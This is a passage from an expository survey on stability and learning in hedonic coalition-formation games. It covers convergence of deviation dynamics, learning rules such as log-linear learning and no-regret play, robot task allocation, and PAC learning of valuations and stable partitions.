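Schwartzman (2023), in *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs*, calls a polynomial bound for all networks a major open problem and proves one for networks that are sparse everywhere. The paper measures sparseness by arboricity, the smallest number of cycle-free networks needed to include every connection. A star has arboricity 1 even though its centre is connected to everyone, so the result covers some networks that a limit on the number of each agent's relationships would exclude.

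At the other extreme, if every pair of agents has a relationship, local search is also polynomial. Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran (2018), in *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems*, lowered the bound for this case from $\phi^5 n^{15.1}$ to $\phi n^{7.83}$, up to a constant factor. This result does not cover networks in which some pairs of agents have no relationship. A missing relationship is the same as a value of zero, but, as Giannakopoulos and colleagues explain, noise would turn those zeros into real relationships.

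Most of these bounds do not carry over to hedonic games. In a party affiliation game, an agent's second move returns it to the side it started on, so its relationships with agents that have not moved cancel out over the two moves. In a hedonic game, the second move may take the agent to a third coalition, and these relationships no longer cancel. Bibak and colleagues extend their polynomial bound to three sides and prove a weaker bound, like Etscheid and Röglin's, for any fixed number of sides. But the exponent in the weaker bound grows roughly with the square of the number of sides, and a hedonic game can have as many coalitions as agents.

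Boodaghians and colleagues study a related model, the network coordination game. Each agent chooses one of $k$ actions and plays a game with each neighbour in which both receive the same payoff. For fixed $k$, they prove a polynomial bound if all agents are neighbours and a quasi-polynomial bound of $n^{O(\log n)}$ for arbitrary networks. Giannakopoulos and colleagues prove a bound proportional to $k^{4\Delta+6} n m^2 \phi$, which is polynomial for any number of actions if $\Delta$ is fixed.

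A symmetric hedonic game is a network coordination game in which the actions are $n$ identical rooms, but these results assume separate noise on the payoff for every combination of actions. With this noise, the rooms would no longer be identical, and agents would receive payoffs from others in different rooms. The only useful bound that applies directly to hedonic games seems to be that of Giannakopoulos and colleagues for agents with few relationships, in which the noise affects only the values.

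The guarantees also depend on moving one agent at a time. Michel and Scott construct networks in which a search that may move up to three nodes at once, whenever this improves the cut, can take $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}$ steps even with uniformly random weights. Their long sequences include moves of three nodes where moving just one would have improved the cut more, so it remains open whether a search that always makes the move that improves the cut most would be fast.

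In all of these models, the two agents in a relationship share a single random value for it. Adding separate noise to each agent's value for the other would make the game asymmetric, and a Nash-stable partition might then not exist.

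## Whether agents who move or learn on their own reach stability

In a symmetric game, agents who keep making Nash deviations always end up in a stable partition, although this can take very long. Without symmetry, they may keep moving forever even though a stable partition exists. Consider three agents with these values:

| | Value for $a$ | Value for $b$ | Value for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent $a$ | – | −1 | −1 |
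| Agent $b$ | 1 | – | 3 |
| Agent $c$ | −1 | 1 | – |

The partition $\{a\},\{b,c\}$ is Nash-stable. Agent $b$ gets 3 with $c$ and would get only 1 with $a$, agent $c$ would get −1 with $a$, and $a$ would not gain by joining them. But if everyone starts alone and $c$ never gets a turn, $b$ can join $a$, $a$ can leave, and the two can repeat these moves forever, even though every move benefits the agent who makes it.

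So even if a stable partition exists, the agents may be unable to reach it, or able to reach it but not certain to. Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, have names for the last two cases. The deviation dynamics, in which agents make improving moves one at a time, "possibly converge" from a starting partition if some sequence of moves ends in a stable partition. They "necessarily converge" if every sequence does. Four games separate these properties when everyone starts alone:

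| Game | A stable partition exists | Some sequence reaches one | Every sequence reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any symmetric game | yes | yes | yes |
| Agents $a$, $b$ and $c$ above | yes | yes | no |
| Three agents in a circle, each valuing the next at 1 and the previous at −1 | yes | no | no |
| Run-and-chase | no | no | no |

In the circle, only the grand coalition is stable. To form it, one agent would have to join the other two, but it values one of them at 1 and the other at −1, so it would gain nothing. The agents instead keep forming pairs, and in each pair the agent who dislikes its partner leaves.

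Whether the agents reach stability also depends on the starting partition and on which improving moves they choose. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ start in the grand coalition, only $a$ wants to move, and once it leaves they are in the stable partition. If all three always make their best available move, they reach the stable partition within two moves wherever they start, because $b$ prefers $c$ to $a$.

A random order of moves also ends this chase. When everyone is alone, three moves are possible, and two of them lead straight to the stable partition. If each possible move is always equally likely to come next, the agents need 1.6 moves on average. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, gives a general version of this argument for players who make best replies. Suppose that from every state some sequence of at most $L$ best replies leads to an equilibrium,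 and that each move in it has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of coming next. Any $L$ consecutive moves then reach an equilibrium with probability at least $\varepsilon^L$, so the probability of still being on the way after $mL$ moves is at most

$$(1 - \varepsilon^L)^m,$$

which tends to zero as $m$ grows. This guarantees that the players arrive eventually, but it says little about when. With $\varepsilon = 1/10$ and $L = 10$, the formula allows for tens of billions of moves.

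### Deciding whether the moves will end

Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski (2022), in *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures*, study agents who need the consent of the coalition they join. If some sequence of moves leads to a stable partition, an authority could guide the agents along it, and if every sequence does, the agents need no authority. They consider several classes of games in which utilities are not sums. In some, agents care about the average value of their companions, and in others only about the size of their coalition. In each class, deciding whether some sequence reaches a stable partition is NP-hard. Deciding whether every sequence does is coNP-hard, so it is NP-hard to decide whether the agents could go on moving forever.

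Zech and Bullinger prove many such results with a single theorem, which covers additively separable games. If a class of games contains even one game without a stable partition, both questions are hard for that class. The two-agent run-and-chase game is additively separable and has no Nash-stable partition, so both questions are hard for Nash stability in additively separable games.

The proof again uses the exact-cover problem with sets of three elements. The game has an agent for each element, an agent for each set, and as many "grouping agents" as a cover needs sets. The set agents start in a coalition with an agent α. Element agents can join the grouping agents in any combination, but a set agent can leave α for one of these groups only if the group contains exactly the three elements of its set. Another agent, β, strongly wants to be with α but dislikes set agents. It joins α only after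 enough set agents have left, which can happen only if their sets form an exact cover.

Until then, β is in a coalition with an agent γ, who connects this construction to a small game in which the agents can move forever. To show that it is hard to decide whether the agents can settle, Zech and Bullinger design γ so that, once β leaves, it can stop the moves in the small game by joining one of its coalitions. They use a copy of the construction for each coalition in the small game's starting partition. If the puzzle has no solution, no γ is ever free to join, and the small game goes on forever.

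γ has the opposite role when the question is whether the agents must settle. It belongs to the small game, and the other members don't move while it is away. In run-and-chase, γ can be the chaser, so the runner has nobody to run from until β leaves γ. An endless chase is therefore possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The theorem holds for utilities computed as sums or as averages, whether or not the average counts the agent itself. It also covers consent rules in which each affected coalition votes, unless both coalitions must be unanimous. More generally, whether a move is allowed must depend only on how it changes the utilities of the agents involved, and an allowed move must stay allowed if it becomes better for them. Zech and Bullinger leave open what happens when several agents move together, or when agents only distinguish friends from enemies.

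If the coalition an agent leaves and the one it joins must both agree unanimously to the move, every sequence of moves ends, but in asymmetric games it can take exponentially many moves even if everyone starts alone. In additively separable games, if $n$ agents start alone and end up in $k$ coalitions, they could always have formed the same coalitions in $n - k$ moves. Each final coalition contains exactly one agent who never moved, and the others can join that agent directly, in the order of their last moves. However, this method requires knowing the long sequence first, and nobody knows whether there is always a fast way to find a short one.

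### When valuations change after a move

Examples in which one agent chases another forever assume that agents never change how much they value each other. Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann (2022), in *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation*, consider this unrealistic and study two ways valuations could change. Resentful agents lower their value for another agent by 1 whenever that agent leaves them, while appreciative agents raise it by 1 whenever that agent joins them.

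Suppose α values β at −2 and β values α at 1. If the agents are resentful, β joins α, α leaves, and β's value for α drops to 0, so β has no reason to follow. If they are appreciative, α's value for β rises to −1 when β first joins and to 0 when β joins again, so α no longer wants to leave. Resentment also ends the chase between $a$ and $b$ in the three-agent game after $a$ has left $b$ once.

Boehmer and colleagues prove that resentful agents, who value others less for leaving them, always stop moving in additively separable games if newcomers need consent. They also stop without this rule if no agent ever joins a coalition it likes less than being alone. In an endless sequence of moves, some agent would have to abandon another infinitely often. The abandoned agent would eventually value the deserter so little that it would rather be alone than join any coalition containing the deserter.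 Each agent can therefore keep joining only agents who no longer leave it, and such moves cannot improve its position forever.

It is still open whether resentful agents with additive utilities always stop if they may also move from one bad coalition to a slightly less bad one. If utilities are averages instead of sums, the agents may never stop. Boehmer and colleagues construct a game with six agents and a round of 18 moves in which every agent leaves every other agent exactly once. Each round lowers all the values by 1, so all averages also fall by 1 and the agents' preferences between the coalitions in the cycle stay the same. Eventually all values are negative and every agent would be better off alone, but the agents can still repeat the 18 moves because each move slightly improves the mover's utility. This construction fails for sums because a round lowers an agent's utility in a group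 of three by twice as much as in a pair.

These guarantees depend on valuations changing by a fixed amount. If β's value for α fell from 1 by 1/4, then by 1/8, then by 1/16, and so on, it would never drop below 1/2 and β would keep chasing α. The final partition is stable only under the new valuations, and the original game still has no stable partition.

### Learning in games with a potential

The agents so far have reacted only to the current partition, but agents who learn can also use what happened earlier. In the room game, where each agent picks one of $n$ identical rooms, the agents can play many rounds and adjust their choices as they go.

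In fictitious play, each agent records how often the others chose each room and picks the room that would be best if the others kept choosing at those frequencies. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that in games with an exact or weighted potential, the recorded frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria. But in these equilibria agents may choose rooms at random, so they need not settle in a stable partition.

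For example, suppose α and β value each other at 1 and choose between two rooms at the same time, each going where it expects the other to be, based on the other's past choices. At first, α suspects that β will go right, and β suspects that α will go left. So α goes right and β goes left. Each has now seen the other choose the opposite room, so they swap. If each initial suspicion counts as half an observation, they swap in every round and never meet. The share of rounds each agent spends in each room approaches one half. Choosing each room with probability one half is an equilibrium, but both agents would be better off together in either room. If they took turns instead, the first to move would join the other and both would stay.

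Fictitious play can also be slow. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) proves that it can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of strategies, even with two players who always receive the same payoff.

In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent at a time reconsiders its room. It usually picks a good one, but sometimes makes a mistake. If $u_i(r)$ is the utility that agent $i$ would get in room $r$, it chooses $r$ with a probability proportional to

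$$e^{u_i(r)/\tau}.$$

The number $\tau$ is called the temperature. When it is high, the agent chooses almost at random, and when it is low, the agent almost always picks its best room.

In a symmetric game, the long-run fraction of time that the agents spend in each combination of rooms is proportional to $e^{\Phi/\tau}$. A single agent's move from $s$ to $s'$ is $e^{\Delta u/\tau}$ times as likely as the move back, where $\Delta u$ is the mover's gain. Because $\Phi$ is an exact potential, this factor equals $e^{\Delta\Phi/\tau}$. If the time spent in each combination is proportional to $e^{\Phi/\tau}$, the agents therefore move from $s$ to $s'$ as often as they move back, and the proportions stay the same.

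As the temperature falls, the agents spend almost all their time in partitions with the highest $\Phi$, which in a symmetric game also have the highest welfare. In the three-agent game with $v(a,b) = 3$, $v(b,c) = 2$ and $v(a,c) = -4$, the agents are in the best partition, $\{a,b\},\{c\}$, 67% of the time in the long run at temperature 1, 87% at temperature 1/2 and 98% at temperature 1/4.

Log-linear learning can therefore escape from a bad stable partition, while Nash deviations cannot. In the four-agent game with values 1, 100 and −100, the agents stay in $\{a,b\},\{c,d\}$ until one of them makes a mistake that lowers its payoff by 1. If $a$ leaves $b$ by mistake, $c$ can gain 99 by joining $a$. At temperature 1/10, an agent is about 22,000 times more likely to stay than to choose a room that lowers its payoff by 1, and at temperature 1/20 it is about 485 million times more likely. A lower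 temperature makes the best partition more likely in the long run, but the agents can take much longer to reach it.

*Game-theoretic Distributed Learning Approach for Heterogeneous-cost Task Allocation with Budget Constraints* (2024) uses log-linear learning for agents who choose among tasks with different costs. The agents have utilities designed so that the game has an exact potential.

### Learning to chase

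The run-and-chase game has no potential and no stable partition, so learners can at best approach its mixed equilibrium, in which both agents choose each of two rooms half the time. Under many learning rules, only the agents' average play approaches this equilibrium.

An agent's regret is what it would have earned by always choosing the one room that was best in hindsight, minus what it actually earned. A no-regret rule makes the average regret per round tend to zero. With values of −1 for α and 1 for β, one agent's gain is the other's loss. If both agents use no-regret rules in such a game, the average probabilities with which they choose each room approach the mixed equilibrium.

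Their current probabilities may behave quite differently. Under a standard rule called multiplicative weights, each agent gradually shifts probability towards the room that is doing better. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which α and β go left. If the agents adjust continuously, these change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = 1 - 2y, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = 2x - 1.$$

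The right-hand sides are the advantages of the left room for α and β. A short calculation shows that the product

$$x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$$

never changes. At the equilibrium it is 1/16, or 0.0625. If α starts undecided and β goes left with probability 0.9, it is 0.0225, so the agents can never reach the equilibrium. Instead α learns to go right, β learns to follow, α learns to go left, β follows again, and after a while both probabilities are back where they started.

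Over a full loop, $x$ and $y$ still average to their equilibrium value of 1/2. Because $x$ returns to its starting value, the changes in $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ add up to zero. This is possible only if $1 - 2y$ averages zero over the loop, so $y$ averages exactly 1/2. The same argument works for $x$.

James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras showed in 2018 that if the agents adjust in steps instead of continuously, the probabilities spiral outwards, towards near-certain choices that keep changing. An organizer who looked only at the averages would think the agents had settled. With more agents, overall play under no-regret learning need not approach a Nash equilibrium even on average.

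Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed that such failures affect a whole class of learning rules. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's behaviour can depend on its own payoffs and the others' actions, but not on the others' payoffs. In 2003 they proved that if players adjust smoothly, without randomness, and based only on the current state, no uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

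In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell proved that an uncoupled rule with random choices can guarantee that players settle in a pure equilibrium whenever one exists, provided they remember the last two rounds. No uncoupled rule can guarantee this if players remember only the previous round. Under their two-round rule, a player repeats its choice if no player changed its choice between the last two rounds and its own choice was a best reply. Otherwise it chooses at random.

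In the room game, this rule eventually leads to a Nash-stable partition if one exists. It would even bring the three agents in the circle into the grand coalition, which no Nash deviation can do. But it searches blindly, and ten agents can choose their rooms in ten billion ways.

### What complexity implies for learning

In an additively separable game, the difficulty of finding a stable partition is a bigger obstacle than the agents' ignorance of one another's payoffs. The agents have only $n(n-1)$ values between them and could share them all, but the complexity results would still limit how quickly any learning rule could find a stable partition.

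Suppose some rule always led to a Nash-stable partition in polynomially many steps whenever the game had one, and each agent needed only polynomial time per step. A computer could then simulate all the agents in any game for that number of steps and check after each step whether the current partition is Nash-stable. If it found no stable partition, the game would have none. This would decide in polynomial time whether a game has a Nash-stable partition, which is an NP-complete problem, so no such rule exists unless P equals NP.

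The argument also applies to agents who make random choices. If they succeeded with probability at least 1/2 whenever a stable partition existed, the chance that twenty independent simulations would all miss it would be less than one in a million. Every problem in NP would then have a fast randomized algorithm, which most computer scientists also consider very unlikely.

The argument assumes little about the agents except that a computer can simulate them from the valuations alone. They may remember everything, exchange messages or act against their own interests. A central planner faces the same limit. The argument does not apply to agents who have outside help, such as an adviser who already knows a stable partition.

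The assumed rule must also work in every game, including the hardest ones. In the covering game with 15 agents, reaching stability would mean solving the covering puzzle, and large puzzles of this kind can be very hard. Deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete even when valuations are restricted to 1 and −1. But a rule that fails in some games could still work quickly in most games that people care about.

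The result is also compatible with slow rules, such as Hart and Mas-Colell's. No-regret rules can make regret small in polynomially many rounds, but this does not contradict the result because low regret does not require a stable partition, as the run-and-chase game shows.

Symmetric games always have a stable partition, but finding one is PLS-complete. If a rule always led agents to stability in polynomially many steps, the same simulation would find a stable partition in polynomial time, and every problem in PLS could then be solved in polynomial time. The hard symmetric games need large and varied values.

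The simulation argument depends on the unproven assumption that PLS contains hard problems, but it applies to every efficient rule, including fictitious play, log-linear learning and rules not yet invented. For agents who make only Nash deviations, researchers have proved without this assumption that some symmetric games take exponentially many moves.

### Robots with suitable preferences

These limits apply to rules that must work in every game. A designer who also chooses the agents' preferences can avoid the hard games. For example, Hasan's payments for federated learning make the valuations symmetric, so every sequence of improving moves ends.

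Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017), in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System*, use a different condition for a swarm of robots that divide tasks among themselves. Each robot chooses one task or none, and its utility depends on the task and on how many robots work on it. For any given task, a robot must never prefer more co-workers to fewer. Jang and colleagues argue that this is often realistic because robots get in each other's way. The robots' preferences among tasks can otherwise differ, for example because each prefers a task nearby.

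To prove that a stable assignment exists, Jang and colleagues add the robots one at a time. Suppose the robots already present have a stable assignment and a new one picks its best task. Some robot on that task may now want to leave because of the extra co-worker. If it does, the others there are back to the number they were content with. The robot that left causes the same problem elsewhere, so one robot at a time may be displaced. Each robot moves at most once, because it chose its new task knowing that it would be the extra worker there, and conditions on that task can only improve afterwards. The $k$-th robot to arrive therefore causes at most $k$ moves, including its own, and $n$ robots need at most

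$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

moves. For 100 robots, this is 5,050. If robots can talk only to their neighbours in a communication network, news of each move takes time to spread, and the total time is at most proportional to $d n^2$, where $d$ is the largest number of links between any two robots.

Jang and colleagues also apply this bound to robots that can all move from the beginning, but their proof covers only robots that become free to move one at a time. The game belongs to the class that Milchtaich had studied in 1996, in which players choose among resources and each has its own tolerance for crowding. Milchtaich obtained the same bound by adding players one at a time, but also found that three players who always make best replies can move in a cycle. The following utilities for three robots produce it:

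| Robot | Utility 4 | Utility 3 | Utility 2 | Utility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | task 3 alone | task 2 alone | task 2 with one other | task 3 with one other |
| 2 | task 1 alone | task 3 alone | task 3 with one other | task 1 with one other |
| 3 | task 2 alone | task 1 alone | task 1 with one other | task 2 with one other |

Everything else is worth 0. Suppose robot 1 starts on task 2 and the other two on task 1. Robot 1 moves to task 3, robot 2 joins it there, and robot 3 moves to task 2. Then robot 1 joins robot 3, robot 2 returns to task 1, and robot 3 joins robot 2, which restores the original assignment. Each move is the best one available to the robot making it. Yet no robot would want to move if each had its favourite task to itself.

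At each step of the cycle, a second robot also wants to move, and its best move would produce a stable assignment. If the robot that moves first is chosen at random, the robots stop after two moves on average. The algorithm of Jang and colleagues picks randomly among competing moves, so an endless cycle is very unlikely to be a problem in practice. Larger games, though, could take many moves to reach stability. Ackermann and Röglin (2008), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, conjecture that for some games of Milchtaich's kind, the expected number of moves in random order grows faster than any polynomial. Their simulations support this, but they have no proof. In the simulations of Jang and colleagues, the robots needed fewer moves than the bound allows.

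A successor, *Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation* (Pusalkar and Adams, 2026), uses a potential instead. It assigns up to 10,000 robots with different capabilities to as many as 5,000 tasks. Robots with the same capabilities choose one leader at random, and only the leaders negotiate. A leader's utility is the amount by which its robots raise the total value of the tasks. When a leader changes its allocation, its gain therefore equals the change in that total, which makes the total an exact potential. The number of steps the leaders take to reach a Nash-stable allocation is at most the product of the number of leaders, the number of tasks and the largest number of followers.

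In simulations, this method ran 29 times faster on average than earlier ones and needed 825 times less communication. Part of the improvement comes from having far fewer players. The leaders' interests also agree by design, whereas Jang and colleagues allow robots from different organizations to pursue different goals.

Designers have less control over the preferences of agents built from language models. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, ran 2,400 trials in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all models from 2023 or 2024, formed coalitions. A coalition was worth more if its members' skills complemented one another and less if it was large, and the members shared its value equally. Nash-stable outcomes made up 73.2% of the total when the prompts led the models through a structured comparison of coalitions, 58.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and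 41.8% with plain prompts.

Guo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a stable partition exists and is easy to find. One condition is that the agents can reliably tell better coalitions from worse ones, which the tested models could not. Different coalition values could be as little as 0.08 apart, but GPT-4 chose reliably only when the difference was above about 0.15, and Llama 3 only above about 0.22. A deviation in these experiments is a model's stated preference for another group, so a model that consistently prefers a bad coalition can still contribute to a stable outcome. The percentages therefore partly measure how consistent the models' answers are.

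## Learning valuations from data and then forming coalitions

To compute a stable partition, an organizer needs to know how the agents value one another, but often has only records of past groups. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a consulting firm that has old project results and peer reviews but cannot afford to try out new teams.

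Sliwinski and Zick (2017), in *Learning Hedonic Games*, study this problem with PAC learning, a standard model of learning from examples. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The learner sees coalitions drawn independently from some unknown distribution $D$, together with the utility that each member got. It then predicts agent $i$'s utility $v_i^*(S)$ for every coalition $S$. The predictions are good enough if

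$$\Pr_{S \sim D}\bigl[v_i^*(S) \neq v_i(S)\bigr] < \varepsilon.$$

The error parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how often the predictions may be wrong for new coalitions drawn from $D$. The confidence parameter $\delta$ limits the probability that an unlucky sample leads to an error rate above $\varepsilon$. A class of games is efficiently PAC learnable if one algorithm succeeds for every game in the class and every $D$, with the number of samples and the running time polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

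Additively separable games pass this test because an agent's utility is linear in the membership of its coalition. Each sampled coalition that contains agent $i$ gives one linear equation in agent $i$'s $n-1$ unknown values. If agent 1 has utility 3 with agent 2 alone and 5 with agents 2 and 3, its value for agent 3 must be 2.

When every coalition is equally likely to be sampled, a small sample is enough to learn the whole game. *ε-fractional Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (2023) proves that, for a class of fractional games with $n$ agents, $4n + 16\log(n/\delta)$ samples determine every valuation exactly with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof depends only on who is in each sampled coalition, so it also works when an agent's value for a coalition is the sum of its values for the members rather than their average. For 100 agents and $\delta = 0.01$, about 550 samples are enough,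 out of roughly $10^{30}$ possible coalitions.

### Why good predictions are not enough

The distribution $D$ may never produce the coalitions that matter for stability. Suppose it produces only $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ in the three-agent game with $v(a,b) = 3$, $v(b,c) = 2$ and $v(a,c) = -4$. The learner can predict the values of both coalitions perfectly, but it has no information about $v(a,c)$. The only Nash-stable partition is $\{a,b\},\{c\}$. If $v(a,c)$ were 4 instead, the only Nash-stable partition would be the grand coalition. The data would look the same in both games, so more samples from $D$ would not help the learner tell them apart.

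Sliwinski and Zick therefore define a weaker goal, based on core stability. A coalition blocks a partition if all its members would be strictly better off in it. A partition $\pi$ is $\varepsilon$-PAC stable if

$$\Pr_{S \sim D}\bigl[S \text{ blocks } \pi\bigr] < \varepsilon.$$

A class of games is PAC stabilizable if some algorithm, for every game in the class and every $D$, has probability at least $1-\delta$ of either finding such a partition or correctly reporting that no core-stable partition exists.

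Additively separable games fail even this test. The counterexample is the five-agent circle with values of 2 and 1 between neighbours. $D$ produces each of the five pairs of neighbours with probability 1/5, so the data never include the values that non-neighbours assign each other. If those values are −4, at least one of the five pairs blocks any given partition, but if they are not negative, the grand coalition is core-stable. The algorithm cannot report that no core-stable partition exists, because there may be one, and any partition it proposes may have a blocking probability of at least 1/5.

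Predictions are still useful if they do not overestimate what agents get in the chosen partition. Sliwinski and Zick show that such a partition is PAC stable in the real game if it is core-stable under the predictions. A coalition that blocks it in the real game would also block it under the predictions, unless the predictions are wrong about that coalition, which is rare under $D$.

### Learning a partition directly

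One can also skip learning the valuations and look for a partition that none of the sampled coalitions blocks. If the sample is large enough, few new coalitions will block it.

Fifty agents have about $10^{47}$ partitions. If a newly sampled coalition blocks a given partition with probability at least 0.05, the probability that none of $m$ sampled coalitions blocks it is at most $0.95^m$. With 2,270 samples, this bound summed over all partitions is below 1%, so the probability that the samples fail to block even one such partition is also below 1%.

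Jha and Zick (2019), in *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts*, prove a bound that grows only linearly with the number of agents. It is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(n \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

and holds for every class of hedonic games. The proof asks how many coalitions there can be such that every combination of blocking and not blocking occurs for some partition. For each coalition $S$ in such a collection, there is a partition that all the others block but $S$ does not. Some member of $S$ then likes $S$ strictly less than every other coalition in the collection that contains that member. Each agent can have only one such least-liked coalition, so the collection has at most $n$ coalitions.

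The bound applies only if an algorithm can always find a partition that no sampled coalition blocks. In the five-agent circle with values of −4, no such partition exists once all five pairs are in the sample.

Igarashi, Sliwinski and Zick (2019), in *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions*, give an algorithm for games in which the members of a coalition must be connected in a network without cycles. Agents may have any preferences over these coalitions. On a star, there are exponentially many of them and the value of one reveals nothing about another, so the valuations are not efficiently learnable. A PAC-stable partition still is, from

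$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

samples, or about 8,500 for 50 agents, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

The algorithm picks one agent of each tree as its root and works up from the leaves. For each agent, it finds the agent's favorite sampled coalition that contains only that agent and agents below it, and that each lower member likes at least as much as the coalition already found for that member. It then builds the partition from these coalitions, starting at the top. If a new coalition blocks the partition, its highest member must prefer it to the coalition that the algorithm found for that member. With enough samples, the probability of this is below $\varepsilon/n$ for each agent, and so below $\varepsilon$ overall. The organizer does not need to know the network in advance, but the network must not contain a cycle. Igarashi and colleagues prove that a single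 cycle makes PAC stabilization impossible in general.

Learning the valuations and learning a partition are therefore separate problems, and either can be possible without the other:

| Class of games | Valuations efficiently learnable | PAC stabilizable |
|---|---|---|
| Additively separable | yes | no |
| Additively separable, with friends and enemies | yes | yes |
| Agents care only about coalition size | yes | no |
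| Connected coalitions in a network without cycles | not in general | yes |

Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023) established the results in the second and third rows in *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games*. In the games with friends and enemies, agents prioritize either having more friends or having fewer enemies. Fioravanti and colleagues mention an application in which researchers fitted a game of the first kind to voting records from the Israeli parliament and compared the resulting coalitions with the actual parties.

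### The computational condition

The five-agent counterexample depends on a distribution whose samples leave most of the game unseen. Fioravanti and colleagues ask whether PAC stability becomes easier to achieve if every coalition has a reasonable chance of appearing. Games in which each agent judges a coalition by the member it likes least are not PAC stabilizable in general, but they are if no coalition is more than a fixed number of times as likely as another.

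For additively separable games, computation is then the likely obstacle. Suppose all coalitions are equally likely and the organizer asks for $\varepsilon = 2^{-n}$. A single blocking coalition would have at least this probability, so the partition must be exactly core-stable. An efficient algorithm is allowed time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, which here is $2^n$. Fioravanti and colleagues conclude that a class of games is not efficiently PAC stabilizable, even under the uniform distribution, if finding a core-stable partition or establishing that none exists takes longer than every polynomial in $2^n$.

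Nobody has proved that additively separable games meet this condition. However, trying all partitions takes that long, and Fioravanti and colleagues think a sufficiently fast method is unlikely for most classes where the core problem is hard. The theorem also leaves open whether an efficient algorithm exists for a fixed $\varepsilon$ such as 0.01.

Symmetric games do not have this obstacle for Nash stability. The partition with the highest welfare is Nash-stable, and an algorithm can find it by first solving the problem for every smaller group of agents. The best partition of a group consists of some coalition and the best partition of everyone else in the group, so the algorithm needs about $3^n$ steps, which is less than $(2^n)^{1.6}$.

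### What carries over to Nash stability

PAC stability does not imply Nash stability. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the grand coalition is PAC stable because $b$ gets 5 there and would get less in either of the two coalitions that $D$ produces. But $a$ and $c$ both want to leave. The result for networks without cycles does not extend to Nash stability either, because two connected agents can play the run-and-chase game, which has no Nash-stable partition.

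Replacing "blocks" with "gives some agent a Nash deviation" in the definition would not help much. A partition of $n$ agents allows at most $n^2$ single-agent moves. With 20 agents, these moves can form at most 400 of the about one million possible coalitions. If all coalitions were equally likely, every partition would pass a test with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, however unstable it was.

The problem of missing data does carry over, as the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$ shows. To find a Nash-stable partition, an organizer needs information about the coalitions that agents could reach from it by one move. Cohen makes this precise for symmetric games, including those in which agents can belong to several coalitions at once. The goal is an outcome in which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving alone. If the data include what each agent got from each companion, it is necessary and sufficient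 that the data cover the outcomes of such moves in a suitable sense. If the data contain only each agent's total, Cohen proves that a stricter condition is sufficient.

### Noisy estimates can destroy symmetry

Ratings and project results are rarely exact, and small errors can remove the guarantee that symmetry provides. Suppose $a$ and $b$ value each other at 0.1, so the pair is Nash-stable. An organizer estimates the two values separately from each agent's own ratings:

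| | $a$'s value for $b$ | $b$'s value for $a$ | Nash-stable partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.1 | 0.1 | together |
| Separate estimates | −0.2 | 0.3 | none |
| Average of the two estimates | 0.05 | 0.05 | together |

With the separate estimates, the organizer would see a run-and-chase game and conclude that no stable partition exists. Averaging the two estimates for each pair makes the estimated game symmetric again, so it has the potential $\Phi$ and a Nash-stable partition, for any number of agents. If the two errors are independent and have the same variance, averaging also halves that variance.

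Errors in the learned values can eliminate every stable partition even when they change no signs. In the five-agent circle, for example, errors of 0.5 are enough to do this by turning equal values of 17.5 between neighbours into 18 and 17.

Averaging guarantees a stable partition only in the estimated game. If the estimates for $a$ and $b$ were −0.5 and 0.3, their average would be −0.1, and the organizer would separate two agents who want to be together. Averaging also makes sense only if the true valuations are symmetric. In a run-and-chase game with true values of −1 and 1, the average is 0, so both partitions look stable although neither is. More data can reveal this mistake, because the two estimates will keep differing if the valuations are asymmetric.

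### Learning over repeated rounds

Agents who can form new coalitions in every round can collect the missing data themselves. Cohen and Agmon (2025), in *Online Learning of Coalition Structures by Selfish Agents*, study symmetric games in which each pair's value varies randomly around a fixed average between −1 and 1. The agents share their data. To measure their progress, one takes the most that any agent could have gained in each round by moving alone, and adds this up over $T$ rounds:

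$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \bigl(\text{best utility } i \text{ could get in round } t - \text{utility of } i \text{ in round } t\bigr).$$

This sum is called the Nash regret. If it grows more slowly than $T$, the average possible gain per round tends to zero.

The algorithm estimates each pair's value by its average so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the two agents spend more rounds together. The agents then form a partition that is nearly Nash-stable under these estimates. The bonus makes unfamiliar companions attractive, so the agents try them. Both members of a pair use the same estimate, which keeps the estimated game symmetric. If agents observe what they get from each companion, the Nash regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most proportional to

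$$\sqrt{n^3\, T \log(n^2 T/\delta)}.$$

For 10 agents, a million rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 152,000, or 0.15 per round, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Halving the average possible gain takes about four times as many rounds.

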